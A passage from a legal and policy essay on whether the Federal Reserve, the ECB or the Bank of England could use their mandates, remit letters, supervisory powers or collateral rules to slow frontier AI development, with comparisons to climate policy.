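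MPs on the Treasury Committee reopened the argument in September, when they launched the inquiry *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). They are asking whether changes to the MPC's remit since 1997 have been beneficial, whether the Bank has ever exceeded that remit, and whether the government or Parliament has undermined the Bank's independence.

In evidence published on 2 December, the Bank defends the system's essential principles but points out that parts of it are unusual. It calls the annual remit perhaps the most obvious difference from other countries, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Many other central banks set their own inflation target or agree one with the government, and their remits come up for review perhaps every five years. The Bank adds that it is ultimately for ministers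 and Parliament to choose the framework.

The history of the climate wording gives some support to a longer remit cycle. The Bank set bond targets for 2025 and 2050 based on a text that the next Chancellor could rewrite within a year. Rising inflation ended the scheme before a new remit could, but companies have little reason to change their long-term plans for a policy that may not outlast a reshuffle. But a five-year remit would make it harder for a newly elected government to change the Bank's direction, or for any government to respond to a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

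The British letters have a democratic advantage over the European arrangement, in which the ECB has to choose among policies itself. An elected minister signs the letters and has to defend them in public. But Parliament does not vote on them, so the Bank's direction comes from the government of the day, not from Parliament as a whole. The threat to independence also seems limited so far, since the committees mostly responded to the growth letters by carrying on with work they had already chosen. No Chancellor used these letters to ask for something the Bank opposed, which would be a much harder test.

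The MPs' inquiry is mainly about monetary policy. Even if it leads to a less frequent remit for the MPC, the Treasury could still write every year to the FPC, which has the more targeted tools.

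## Does the Federal Reserve have any comparable text?

The Fed has nothing like Article 127 or a remit letter. Its instructions for monetary policy are a single sentence that does not mention government policy. Its powers over banks are broader, but it can use them only to deal with a financial problem.

The sentence is section 2A of the Federal Reserve Act. The current text, in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*, requires the Fed's Board of Governors and the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, to keep long-run growth of "the monetary and credit aggregates" (the total amounts of money and credit in the economy) in line with the economy's long-run potential to increase production. The purpose is to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates".

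People usually call this the dual mandate, although it has three goals. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* explains that long-term interest rates tend to settle at moderate levels when jobs are easy to find and prices are stable. Congress did not rank employment below price stability, so the Fed has no secondary objective in the European or British sense.

Congress also left the Fed to decide what the goals mean in practice. The FOMC has published its interpretation since 2012, most recently in the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026). The FOMC defines stable prices as 2% inflation but sets no fixed number for employment because, in its view, the highest level the economy can sustain changes over time, largely for reasons unrelated to monetary policy.

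### No duty to support the President's policies

As Zaring and Zhang point out, the Fed does not have to support the President's economic policy, and some would argue that it may not take direction from the President or the Treasury Secretary at all. Zaring and Zhang trace its independence in monetary policy to a 1951 agreement with the Treasury. Before then, the Fed had held interest rates down for years to help the government finance its war debts.

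In the second-homes example, the British Treasury could put a target for reducing purchases into its letter to the FPC, which would then have a duty to support it. A US president with the same aim could announce a target, publish a strategy and sign an executive order, but the Fed's goals would stay the same. The president's main influence on the Fed is the power to nominate its governors, whom the Senate must confirm.

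This also limits a president who wants AI to move faster. If the White House asked the Fed for cheaper credit for data centres, the Fed would have no clause to base that policy on either.

### When the Fed had to discuss the President's goals

The United States came close to having something like a remit letter in the 1970s. Steelman (2011), in *The Federal Reserve's "Dual Mandate"*, describes a proposal by Senator Hubert Humphrey under which the President would have submitted recommendations for monetary policy. The Fed's Board would have had 15 days to explain any deviation it proposed. The proposal resembled the British comply-or-explain rule, but Congress did not pass it. In 1977 Congress instead enacted the goals in section 2A, copying the wording of a resolution from two years earlier.

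A weaker version followed in 1978 with the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act, usually known as the Humphrey-Hawkins Act. It set national targets of 4% unemployment and 3% inflation within five years. It also amended section 2A to require the Fed to report to Congress twice a year. In each report, the Fed had to set out how its plans related to the short-term goals in the President's latest economic report, and to any that Congress had approved. The U.S. Code's *Maintenance of long run growth of monetary and credit aggregates* (1998) preserves the old text.

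The Fed therefore had to discuss the President's goals but did not have to adopt them. It could depart from its own plans if conditions changed, as long as it explained why. The plans concerned only the total growth of money and credit, so the President could not have used this clause to ask for less lending to one industry.

The targets did little to constrain the Fed. Under Paul Volcker, it cut inflation from more than 13% in 1980 to roughly 3% in 1983, while unemployment rose from about 7% to more than 10%. Volcker told senators in 1981 that the 4% unemployment target was out of reach in the short run. Members of Congress accused him of ignoring half of his mandate, but Steelman notes that the targets were "not binding in any real sense".

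Congress removed the reporting requirements from section 2A in December 2000, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's 2021 edition. The Fed still reports to Congress twice a year under section 2B, but that section does not mention the President's goals.

Another lapsed law, the Credit Control Act of 1969, would have been more useful to a government that wanted to hold back one industry. It let the President authorise the Fed to restrict any kind of credit in order to control inflation. Jimmy Carter used it in March 1980, and the Fed responded by restraining consumer credit, among other measures. The Act expired in 1982. Even while it was in force, a president would have had to argue that lending to the industry was causing inflation.

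### What the Fed must show before it restricts a bank

Interest rates affect all borrowers, but bank supervisors can look at particular kinds of loan, so supervision is a more promising way to affect lending to AI companies. The Fed supervises the holding companies that own the largest US banks, as well as some banks directly. However, its supervisory powers are all tied to financial risk.

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets supervisors take enforcement action against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice", for example by ordering it to stop. The Act does not define the phrase, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor notes. In a 1997 case that Zaring and Zhang cite, a federal appeals court required the supervisor to show a reasonably foreseeable "undue risk to the institution".

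The risk therefore has to fall on the bank. If a bank has lent a sum equal to half its capital to one data-centre developer, whose only tenant may not pay the rent, the Fed might well call that unsafe. Suppose instead that the bank has made a small loan to a highly profitable AI company, and the Fed's examiners believe the company's next model could be dangerous to the public. That loan is probably sound, however serious the danger.

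The Fed has also made this power harder to use. Enforcement now requires an abnormally high probability of abnormal harm, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told examiners to focus on weaknesses that could damage a bank's finances or make it fail.

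The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, went further in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026). According to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs*, this was the first regulation to define "unsafe or unsound practices." It also requires examiners to prioritize material financial risks when they tell a bank to correct a problem. The rule does not bind the Fed, but the Fed's own principles take a similar approach.

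**Enhanced standards for large banks.** Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, requires the Fed to set stricter standards for the largest banks, generally those with at least $250 billion in assets. The standards must serve to prevent or reduce risks to US financial stability, but the Fed does not have to show that a particular bank has done anything wrong.

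Section 165 also requires stress tests, in which the Fed estimates whether banks have enough capital to survive a hypothetical downturn. The Fed has a lot of freedom to design the scenarios, so it could include a collapse in the value of AI companies. The test's purpose would still have to be finding out whether banks could absorb the losses. The Fed also plans to apply tougher standards to fewer banks (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

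The Treasury Secretary chairs the **Financial Stability Oversight Council**, and the Fed has one of its ten votes. The council can place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision if it finds that the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. A large private lender to data centres might qualify, but an AI developer would not, because the law covers only companies predominantly engaged in financial activities.

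The council can also recommend stricter standards for a financial activity under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The regulator must impose those standards or similar ones, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. This is the nearest thing in current US law to a Treasury letter, since the Treasury Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, chairs the council. But the council must first determine that the activity could create or increase the risk of significant financial problems spreading through the system. The Treasury Secretary cannot satisfy that condition by declaring that slower AI development is government policy. Whether AI borrowing poses such a risk is a question about financial stability.

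### The Fed's record on climate

The Fed's treatment of climate change shows how narrowly it reads these powers. In *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"* (Powell, 2023), delivered at a conference in Stockholm, Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026, said that the Fed should "stick to our knitting" and leave climate policy to elected politicians. He considered it inappropriate to use monetary policy or supervision to promote a greener economy without explicit legislation from Congress.

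In his footnotes, Powell contrasted the Fed's dual mandate with the "somewhat more expansive mandates" of the ECB and the Bank of England. He was speaking six months after the ECB announced its tilt towards greener companies. He said only that the Fed had no similar instruction, not that the ECB was wrong.

He did accept a limited role in supervision. The public expects supervisors to make sure that banks manage their material risks, including those that climate change can cause. For example, a bank might hold thousands of mortgages on houses that are likely to flood. In 2022 the Fed had announced a pilot exercise in which six of the largest US banks would test their exposure to climate scenarios. It promised that the results would not affect the banks' capital requirements.

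In October 2023 the Fed joined the OCC and the FDIC in issuing guidance on how large banks should manage climate-related financial risks. In *Statement by Chair Jerome H. Powell on Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk* (Powell, 2023), Powell supported the guidance because it was only about risk management, and added that the Fed's role did not include telling banks which businesses they could lend to. If the Fed applied the same principle to AI, it could ask a bank how it would cope with a data-centre developer's default, but could not tell the bank to stop financing data centres on the grounds that AI was advancing too quickly.

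The Fed later gave up most of this limited role. In January 2025 it left the Network for Greening the Financial System, an international group of central banks and supervisors, saying the group's work had spread beyond the Fed's statutory mandate. That October, the three agencies withdrew the 2023 guidance, arguing it was unnecessary because their general standards already required banks to manage all material risks. They did not say the guidance had been unlawful, so a future Fed could probably issue something similar.

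Powell had also called it *inappropriate*, not illegal, for the Fed to pursue climate goals without legislation. He was mainly concerned that the Fed would weaken the case for its independence if it chose its own causes. A chair with a different view of the Fed's role might disagree, so Powell's position does not settle what the law allows.

### Could the Fed give itself a new goal?

Zaring and Zhang address the legal question more directly by testing two ways the Fed might use its existing tools to pursue climate goals.

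One option is to buy green companies' bonds, the American equivalent of the ECB's tilt. In normal times the Fed buys mainly US government bonds and mortgage securities, and tries not to favour any sector. It bought corporate bonds in 2020 only because of the pandemic, under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which requires "unusual and exigent circumstances". Zaring and Zhang note that it generally bought through funds that held many companies' bonds, so it did not have to choose among them. Congress has never suggested that the Fed may use emergency lending to promote its other policy priorities.

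They expect that energy companies left out of a green programme would sue, and that the courts would probably stop it. A programme to disfavour AI developers would have much the same legal weakness. The Fed also sold its corporate bonds in 2021, so such a programme would have few holdings to adjust.

Zaring and Zhang are more open to climate stress tests, because Congress told the Fed to run stress tests and let it design the scenarios. They think a test's legality depends on its purpose. A test of whether banks could survive climate-related losses should be legally safe, but one designed to discourage banks from lending to oil companies because those companies damage the planet would make the Fed a climate regulator. By the same reasoning, the Fed could test banks against a crash in AI shares, but it could not make the test harsher on data-centre loans to slow down AI.

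The Fed's past practice also matters. Since its founding, the Fed has helped banks pay one another, so Zaring and Zhang think it has a strong claim to develop new payment systems for banks. It has never offered accounts to ordinary people, so they think it would need explicit approval from Congress to start. The Fed has even less history to rely on for slowing a technology. The closest precedent is probably the credit restraints of 1980, which depended on a law that no longer exists.

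Some people think the Fed's existing mandates are already broad enough to cover climate risk. Graham Steele, who later became a senior Treasury official under President Biden, argued in 2020 that regulators could include climate shocks and the transition to clean energy in their stress tests. He has also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to financial regulation. If he is right, the Fed has more room to act than Zaring and Zhang suppose. They count only 83 court cases involving the Fed between 2010 and 2020, and admit it might adopt a controversial new mandate without being sued.

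But Steele's argument starts from the harm climate change could do to the financial system. It supports treating climate as a source of financial risk. Powell accepted that in principle, although he would have done much less about it than Steele. A measure to slow AI needs a broader power, because its purpose is to change what AI companies do even if their lenders are safe.

Zaring and Zhang also give an example of what clear authority would look like. A bill that passed the House of Representatives but never became law would have required the Fed to carry out all its functions in a way that helped to eliminate racial disparities in jobs, income, wealth and credit. It specifically listed monetary policy and bank supervision. Zaring and Zhang think the bill would have satisfied the major questions doctrine, although particular measures might still have breached the constitutional guarantee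 of equal protection.

They doubt that such mandates are wise, even when Congress approves them. If the Fed had to buy green bonds while trying to bring down inflation, it would stimulate one part of the economy while restraining the rest. A mandate to slow AI would cause less trouble in a year like 2026, when inflation is too high and data centres are adding to demand. It would be much harder to follow in a recession, when the Fed would be trying to revive investment while holding back one of the largest sources of it.

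### What the current leadership thinks

Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated to succeed Powell, has chaired the Fed since May 2026. At his confirmation hearing, he said the Fed had strayed from its mandate and promised to focus more narrowly on prices and employment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh's task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026). In an August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), he called short-term interest rates the "predominant tool" for achieving the dual mandate. Outside a crisis, he wants the Fed to make little or no use of unconventional policies to spur the economy. He is therefore unlikely to resume buying corporate bonds, let alone to choose among companies.

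Warsh is mostly optimistic about AI. In July he said the United States was likely to be a "big winner" from it (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner' in AI race*, 2026). He has also argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow the Fed to cut interest rates.

Warsh paid more attention to the dangers in November. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that he warned of widespread job losses, and of a fall in share prices if investments in AI disappoint. Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that Fed staff have begun to plan for outcomes ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure. Throughout, Warsh treats AI as an outside change to the economy that the Fed must respond to, and he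 has not proposed that the Fed try to influence how fast it develops.

His choice of advisers also makes such a proposal unlikely. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names three leaders of the task force that will study AI's economic effects: the technology investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. They may well give good advice on productivity, but all three have ties to companies that build or finance AI.

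### Does AI threaten maximum employment?

Someone looking for a legal basis in the Fed's existing mandate would probably start with Congress's instruction to promote maximum employment. AI may put a lot of people out of work, so the Fed could argue that it is allowed, or even required, to slow AI down.

This argument avoids some of the problems with the European and British texts. The employment goal is in the statute, it ranks equally with price stability, and the Fed does not need another institution to tell it what employment policy to support. Warsh has asked what AI will mean for "the employment side of the Fed's mandate".

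The difficulty is that the Fed's usual response to job losses from AI, lowering interest rates, would also make it cheaper to build data centres. Suppose AI lets insurers and law firms do the same work with far fewer people. Those who lose their jobs spend less, so shops and restaurants lose customers and cut staff too. Wages grow more slowly and there is less pressure on prices. The Fed would normally then lower rates to encourage households to spend and businesses to invest and hire.

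A simple formula, adapted from one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, shows this more exactly:

interest rate = 1 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + (sustainable unemployment − actual unemployment)

All the figures are percentages. The 1 is an assumed interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Sustainable unemployment is the lowest rate that the economy can maintain without pushing up inflation. Warsh does not think that the Fed can rely on any such formula, but it does show the direction in which each change pushes interest rates. The following cases are invented:

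| Case | Inflation | Actual unemployment | Sustainable unemployment | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 2% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| AI displaces workers, who could find other jobs if demand were higher | 2% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| AI displaces workers, who cannot fill the available jobs | 2% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| AI investment boom without displacement | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4.5% |
| AI investment boom with displacement | 3% | 6% | 4% | 2.5% |

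Displacement never raises the interest rate. It lowers the rate in the second case and leaves it unchanged in the third. The rate rises above 3% only in the fourth case, because of inflation. In the last case inflation is just as high, but the Fed sets a lower rate because people are out of work.

The third case is the most troubling for workers. If a translator's skills are no longer in demand, cheaper credit may create jobs that she cannot do, and the extra spending mostly raises prices. The economist Gottfried Haberler similarly warned Congress in 1945 that more spending could not eliminate unemployment by itself, because workers cannot move quickly from places with too few jobs to places with too few workers. In these circumstances the Fed would probably conclude that maximum employment had fallen. Governments could provide retraining or income support, but the Fed has no power to provide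 either.

The Fed's position in late 2026 looks more like the table's boom case than its displacement case. Rugaber reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data-centre construction for faster price increases, and that many on the rate-setting committee have signalled support for further rate rises. The committee would be raising rates because of inflation, not the pace of AI.

Slower AI development could plausibly leave more people employed in the long run if it gave them ten years to change careers instead of two. But the Fed would have to raise interest rates now, which would eliminate jobs in construction, retail and other industries, to prevent later losses that it cannot forecast well. Warsh says the Fed does not yet know whether AI will mostly complement workers or compete with them. Section 2A also ties the growth of money and credit to the economy's potential to increase production.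 If AI raises that potential, the Fed would struggle to argue that Congress wanted it to hold AI back.

The Fed could avoid most of this harm by using a more precise tool, such as higher capital requirements for loans to AI developers. But section 2A covers the total growth of money and credit, not which industries receive it. The laws on bank supervision let the Fed examine particular kinds of lending, but their purpose is to keep banks safe and the financial system stable. The Fed would need a new law from Congress to use its supervisory powers to slow AI and protect jobs.

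## Could the European or British texts support a measure meant to slow AI?

Unlike the Fed, the ECB and two of the Bank of England's committees have a legal duty to support economic policy that politicians set. Whether they could use that duty to slow AI depends largely on what the policy is. At the end of 2026, both the EU and the UK want more investment in AI, so a central bank that tried to slow AI would be working against the policy it has to support. The British government could change its policy with a single letter, but the EU would find it much harder to change its own.

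### Which EU policy would the ECB be supporting?

If the ECB lent banks less against the bonds of frontier AI developers and openly said it wanted to slow those developers down, it would have to name the economic policy it was supporting. The obvious candidate is the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024.

The Act probably counts as a general economic policy, at least on the broad reading of Article 127. That reading includes internal market rules, and the EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to harmonise that market. The Act applies to companies in almost every industry.

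However, the Act is not meant to slow AI. Its aims under Article 1 include a better internal market, wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The Act sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, so a developer that meets its duties can train larger models as often as it likes.

Those duties are fairly precise. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses.

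The ECB could support these rules without making much policy of its own, for example by applying a larger haircut to the bonds of any developer that the Commission had found in breach. But this would enforce safety rules, which is different from slowing AI. Suppose developer A skips a required test, while developer B does every test and triples the computing power it uses each year. The ECB could penalise A, even though B is moving faster, and would have to stop once A had done the test.

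To penalise B as well, the ECB would have to decide how fast is too fast, and the Act doesn't specify this. A "safe pace" for AI is no easier to define than social justice, which Ioannidis and colleagues consider too vague for the ECB to support.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not help the case for a measure meant to slow AI. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that generate fake nude images of people. Legislators are evidently willing to prohibit particular uses of AI, but they did not try to slow the technology itself.

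The EU has specific targets for expanding AI capacity, which conflict with slowing AI. The Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training advanced models. The ECB favours precise policies when choosing what to support, so these programmes have a stronger claim than any general concern about the speed of AI.

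Article 3 TEU also weighs against a measure meant to slow AI, because it requires the Union to "promote scientific and technological advance". Someone who wants slower AI could reasonably reply that advance need not mean speed, and that research on making AI safe is scientific progress too. But the Commission, Parliament and Council would have to decide whether to accept that argument. The ECB cannot act on its own theory of technological progress and count that as supporting the Union's economic policies.

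The ECB might instead rely on employment or health, which Article 9 TFEU requires all EU institutions to take into account. But the ECB only has to consider them, and the EU's employment policies favour training and job creation over delaying new technology.

A slowing measure could also breach Article 7 TFEU, which requires the Union's policies to be consistent. Ioannidis and colleagues read this to mean that an institution must not take decisions that counter policies promoted by the others. If the Commission is raising money for data centres while the ECB deliberately makes them more expensive, the ECB would struggle to explain how the two policies are consistent.

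### Can a policy on one industry be "general"?

Ioannidis and colleagues exclude policies limited to specialised industry sectors. Frontier AI development looks like a clear example of such a sector, because only a few companies in the world do it.

The best counter-argument comes, unintentionally, from the ECB's chief economist. In a March speech, *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026) described AI as a potentially transformative general-purpose technology that, like electricity, could reshape entire production processes and economic structures. If he is right, a policy on how quickly AI arrives would affect nearly every employer in Europe. Similarly, a plan to halve the electricity supply would not be a specialised policy for power companies, even if only they had to carry it out.

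A cap on the size of training runs would look sectoral on its own, but much more general as part of a plan to manage AI's effects on jobs, schools, energy and competition. The EU has adopted neither such a cap nor such a plan.

### What if EU leaders called for slower AI?

The European Council could change the answers to the first two questions of the four-part test, which concern the goal and who defines it. Its priorities should guide the ECB's, and the Council of national ministers adopts the broad economic guidelines on the basis of a European Council conclusion. The ministers can vote by qualified majority, but the European Council normally decides by consensus, so one government could keep the goal of slower AI out of the conclusion.

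The wording of the guidelines would matter a great deal. Suppose they called for AI to develop "at a pace that society can absorb". The ECB would have a goal but would have to work out for itself what society can absorb. Suppose instead that they asked governments to limit growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs to 50% a year until 2030, as part of a wider plan to help workers change jobs. The ECB would then be supporting a policy that others had shaped. The guidelines would be addressed to the member states and the Union's economic policymakers, so the ECB could follow them without taking instructions.

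Two problems would remain. First, the guidelines are only recommendations, so the ECB might end up supporting a policy that national governments were free to ignore. Second, the AI Act and the programmes for data centres would still exist. Ioannidis and colleagues treat legal acts as the main sign of the institutions' priorities, but they also describe the Article 121(2) guidelines as "of primary importance". If the guidelines and the legislation disagreed, the ECB could cite the paper to support following either. EU leaders would have to change their spending programmes too, or at least explain how Europe can build more data centres while slowing frontier AI.

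### What could the ECB still do?

Even with a clear policy to support, the ECB would have few ways to act on it. It stopped reinvesting in corporate bonds at the end of 2024, so it has no purchases to tilt. It could raise interest rates only if inflation required it. It also supervises the euro area's largest banks, but the secondary objective would not help it there. Ioannidis and colleagues note that the objective is in the Treaty's chapter on monetary policy and relates to monetary functions. Bank supervision is a separate task under its own regulation.

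The remaining tool is the ECB's collateral rules. Under these rules, the ECB can accept euro-denominated bonds from American companies, so this tool could reach some of the biggest AI spenders. Its corporate bond purchases could not, because they were limited to issuers incorporated in the euro area.

But the effect would be tiny. Suppose a bank pledges €100 million of an AI company's bonds, against which it can borrow €90 million, and the ECB cuts that amount by 5%, the climate factor's maximum reduction. The bank can borrow €4.5 million less. If it has to pay half a percentage point more to borrow that sum elsewhere, it loses €22,500 a year, or about 0.02% of the bonds' value. A company that expects large profits from AI would hardly notice, even if the bank passed on the whole cost.

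Refusing the bonds altogether would be more serious. On the same assumptions, the bank would lose €450,000 a year, or 0.45%. But a bank would bear that cost only if it needed to pledge those bonds and had nothing else to offer. Funds and insurers that hold the same bonds would carry on as before. The ECB would also struggle to show that a total ban was proportionate if it did so little to slow AI.

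Europe's small share of AI computing capacity further limits what an ECB measure could do. Stan (2026) reports in *Lagarde* that Europe hosts 5% of the world's capacity and the United States three-quarters. Even if an ECB measure stopped a tenth of Europe's capacity from operating, the world total would fall by only 0.5%, and developers could probably replace the lost capacity elsewhere.

### What ECB officials said about AI in 2026

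The figures on computing capacity come from a speech in Vienna on 14 September, in which Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, argued that Europe needs more AI. Ecker (2026) reports in *Lagarde in Wien* that she said financing AI must now be the top priority and that rapid adoption could raise productivity by up to 4% over a decade. She called for European models and more data centres, and put the investment gap for data centres at up to €600 billion.

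Lagarde's reasons were partly about sovereignty. The United States produced 59 notable AI models last year and China 35, while France and Britain produced one each. Stan reports that she warned a trade partner could threaten to withdraw access to AI, or change its terms, in a dispute over tariffs or digital taxes. On 1 October, she again said that Europe should not depend on a switch that someone else controls, according to Boursorama's *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques* (2026).

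The discussion after the Vienna speech turned to the American AI executives, including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had just called for regulation to slow AI development for safety reasons. Lagarde agreed that AI needs rules, but Ecker reports that she doubted the executives' motives and did not believe their recent statements. She declined to comment on President Trump's rejection of their appeal. At the same event, Martin Kocher, Austria's central bank governor and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, said that regulation should do more to promote innovation and less to hold it back.

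Lagarde had made a similar argument the previous November, when RTÉ reported her warning that Europe was jeopardising its future by "missing the boat" on AI. In August 2026 she added an argument about competition, citing research described in Cyprus Mail's *Lagarde says Europe must scale up to revive long-term growth* (2026). When the share of domestic competitors that a company believes are investing in AI rises by one percentage point, the company's own expected AI investment rate rises by about 0.6 points. The effect largely stops at national borders, so she wants to remove the barriers between national markets. Someone trying to slow AI might see the same finding as a reason to keep those barriers.

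Other officials sounded more measured but did not disagree. Lane sees AI spreading rapidly among euro area firms and workers, and thinks it can support productivity growth. *From heritage to renewal*, a speech from Germany's Bundesbank, suggests that AI could become a "litmus test" of whether Europe can consider competitiveness and sovereignty together.

None of these speeches changes the ECB's legal duties, and a future president could think differently. Lagarde also appealed mostly to governments and legislators. She wants them to integrate Europe's capital markets so that private savings can pay for AI, and has not suggested that the ECB buy data-centre bonds. Still, the Governing Council would have to choose to act on any new guideline, and its president currently sees too little AI as a greater danger than too much.

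### One sentence in the Chancellor's letters

In Britain a change of policy would be much simpler. Suppose that the Chancellor, John Healey, writes new letters to the MPC, the FPC and the PRC. He describes the government's economic policy as before, but adds one sentence:

> The government's economic policy includes slowing the development of frontier AI, so that workers, businesses and public services have time to adapt.

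Healey would not need a vote in Parliament to change the remit. His October letter to the MPC says that changes will ordinarily come at fiscal events such as Budgets, according to Financial News. But the Act requires at least one letter a year and allows more, so he could write sooner.

The sentence sets no target and does not define frontier AI. Those omissions would probably make it unusable for the ECB. In Britain it could still bind the MPC and the FPC, even if it left them a lot to work out.

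The MPC would have to support the new policy, as long as doing so did not harm price stability. A Treasury representative attends its meetings and could remind members of the clause, but cannot vote.

The MPC could do very little to slow AI by raising interest rates. A rise of a quarter of a percentage point would add £2.5 million a year to the cost of a £1 billion floating-rate loan for a data centre, which would stop few developers. It would also add about £500 a year to the interest on a £200,000 mortgage. The MPC could reasonably refuse to impose that cost on households for such a small effect on AI.

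The clause might matter more when the MPC has a choice about timing. Its remit lets it tolerate a temporary departure from the inflation target to avoid "undesirable volatility in output". Suppose it could bring inflation back to 2% in 18 months with higher interest rates, or in 24 months with lower ones. The AI clause would favour higher rates, while the government's objectives for growth and employment would usually favour lower ones. The Act names growth and employment, so the MPC could give those objectives more weight.

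The clause would have a clearer use if the Bank bought corporate bonds again, because the MPC could exclude AI developers, much as it excluded companies that mined coal for power stations. Healey has kept the bond-buying facility open through 2027–28, but under the remit, the committee is expected to consider such unconventional tools when interest rates are close to their lower limit. With inflation above target, rates seem unlikely to fall that far soon.

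The FPC would have the same duty, subject to its financial stability objective, and it has more precise tools, which it would at least have to examine seriously. Its most promising option would be to make banks hold more capital against loans secured on data centres, which probably count as commercial property.

Most data centres do not train frontier models. They store hospital records, process payments and run ordinary websites. If frontier developers used 5% of the space in British data centres and the FPC raised the cost of lending to all data centres equally, other users would bear £19 of the extra cost for every £1 borne by frontier developers. The FPC could try to target only data centres with AI tenants, but a bank cannot easily tell what its borrower's tenants are doing with their computers. A developer that found Britain too expensive could also train its models in another country.

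The FPC could therefore refuse to issue a direction if it judged the burden disproportionate to the benefit. It is also unsettled whether the FPC can act when financial stability is not at risk, and whether the growth limit in section 9C applies. The FPC could instead recommend that the PRA act, though a recommendation is weaker than a direction.

The Act requires the FPC to reply to the recommendations in Healey's letter, but not to the description of economic policy. If Healey wanted the committee to explain why it had done nothing, he should include slower AI in both parts.

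Healey would also have to deal with the rest of part A. In October, HM Treasury defined the government's strategy to include raising investment and removing "barriers to our productive capacity". If those words stayed, the FPC would have to support both more investment overall and less investment in AI, one of its fastest-growing forms. The committee could decide how to balance the two, but it would then be making the kind of political choice that the letters are meant to prevent. Healey could avoid this by stating which aim comes first.

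The PRC would have no duty to support the policy. If Healey made slower AI a formal recommendation, the committee would only have to consider it and reply. It could raise capital requirements on loans to AI developers only if it had good evidence that those loans were riskier than the current rules assume.

The PRC could easily refuse. It would satisfy the law by replying that it had considered the pace of AI, found no additional risk to banks and decided to do nothing. It could also cite the PRA's growth objective as a reason not to restrict AI lending.

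### Is AI safety "economic policy"?

The argument so far depends on slowing AI being economic policy. If it isn't, the Treasury cannot specify it for the MPC or the FPC, or make recommendations about it to the PRC under section 30B, which covers only aspects of the government's economic policy.

The best argument that slowing AI counts as economic policy is that it affects the same investment, companies and jobs as speeding AI up, which few people would deny is economic policy. The government is already trying to speed it up. Its 2025 industrial strategy includes Digital and Technologies among eight priority sectors, and it has accepted a recommendation to expand public computing power for AI research twentyfold by 2030. The words "to be taken to be" in the Act also leave a committee little room to object.

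The best argument on the other side is that the purpose of slowing AI is not economic. Many people who want to slow frontier AI fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Preventing those things is a matter of public safety and national security, even if a disaster would also be very expensive. A war would damage the economy too, but that does not make defence policy economic. If every policy with large economic effects counted as "economic policy", the term would limit nothing, and the Chancellor could use a remit letter to recruit the Bank for almost any purpose. If Parliament had wanted that, it could have written "government policy" instead.

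The result probably depends on how the Treasury justifies the clause. The hypothetical sentence refers to workers, businesses and public services, which all need time to adapt, so it sounds like economic policy. A clause about preventing the loss of human control would be more vulnerable. Rishi Sunak's 2021 net-zero wording is a useful model because it described a kind of growth the government wanted, rather than presenting climate protection as a separate goal. A Treasury lawyer would probably advise Healey to do the same with AI.

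But drafting would not be enough if ministers gave speeches about catastrophe while the letter mentioned only retraining, because the economic reason would then look like a pretext.

The EU has partly avoided this problem by adopting the AI Act as internal market law, even though the Act also protects health and safety. A future EU law that limited the pace of AI might count as economic policy in the same way.

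### How AI compares with climate

Climate policy is the best precedent for using a secondary objective this way, but slowing AI lacks most of the conditions that made climate a favourable case.

| Condition | Climate | Slower frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | European Climate Law; net zero in the UK letters | None; both governments want more AI |
| Treaty support in the EU | Several provisions, including Article 11 TFEU | None specific; Article 3 TEU promotes technological advance |
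| Agreed target | Emission cuts by fixed dates | None |
| Data on companies | Published emissions | Training computation, which developers report to regulators but often keep private |
| Financial risk | Rises with exposure to a sudden climate policy | Depends on debt and profits, not on how fast a company develops AI |
| Bonds to tilt | Reinvestments until 2024 at the ECB and 2022 at the Bank of England | None |

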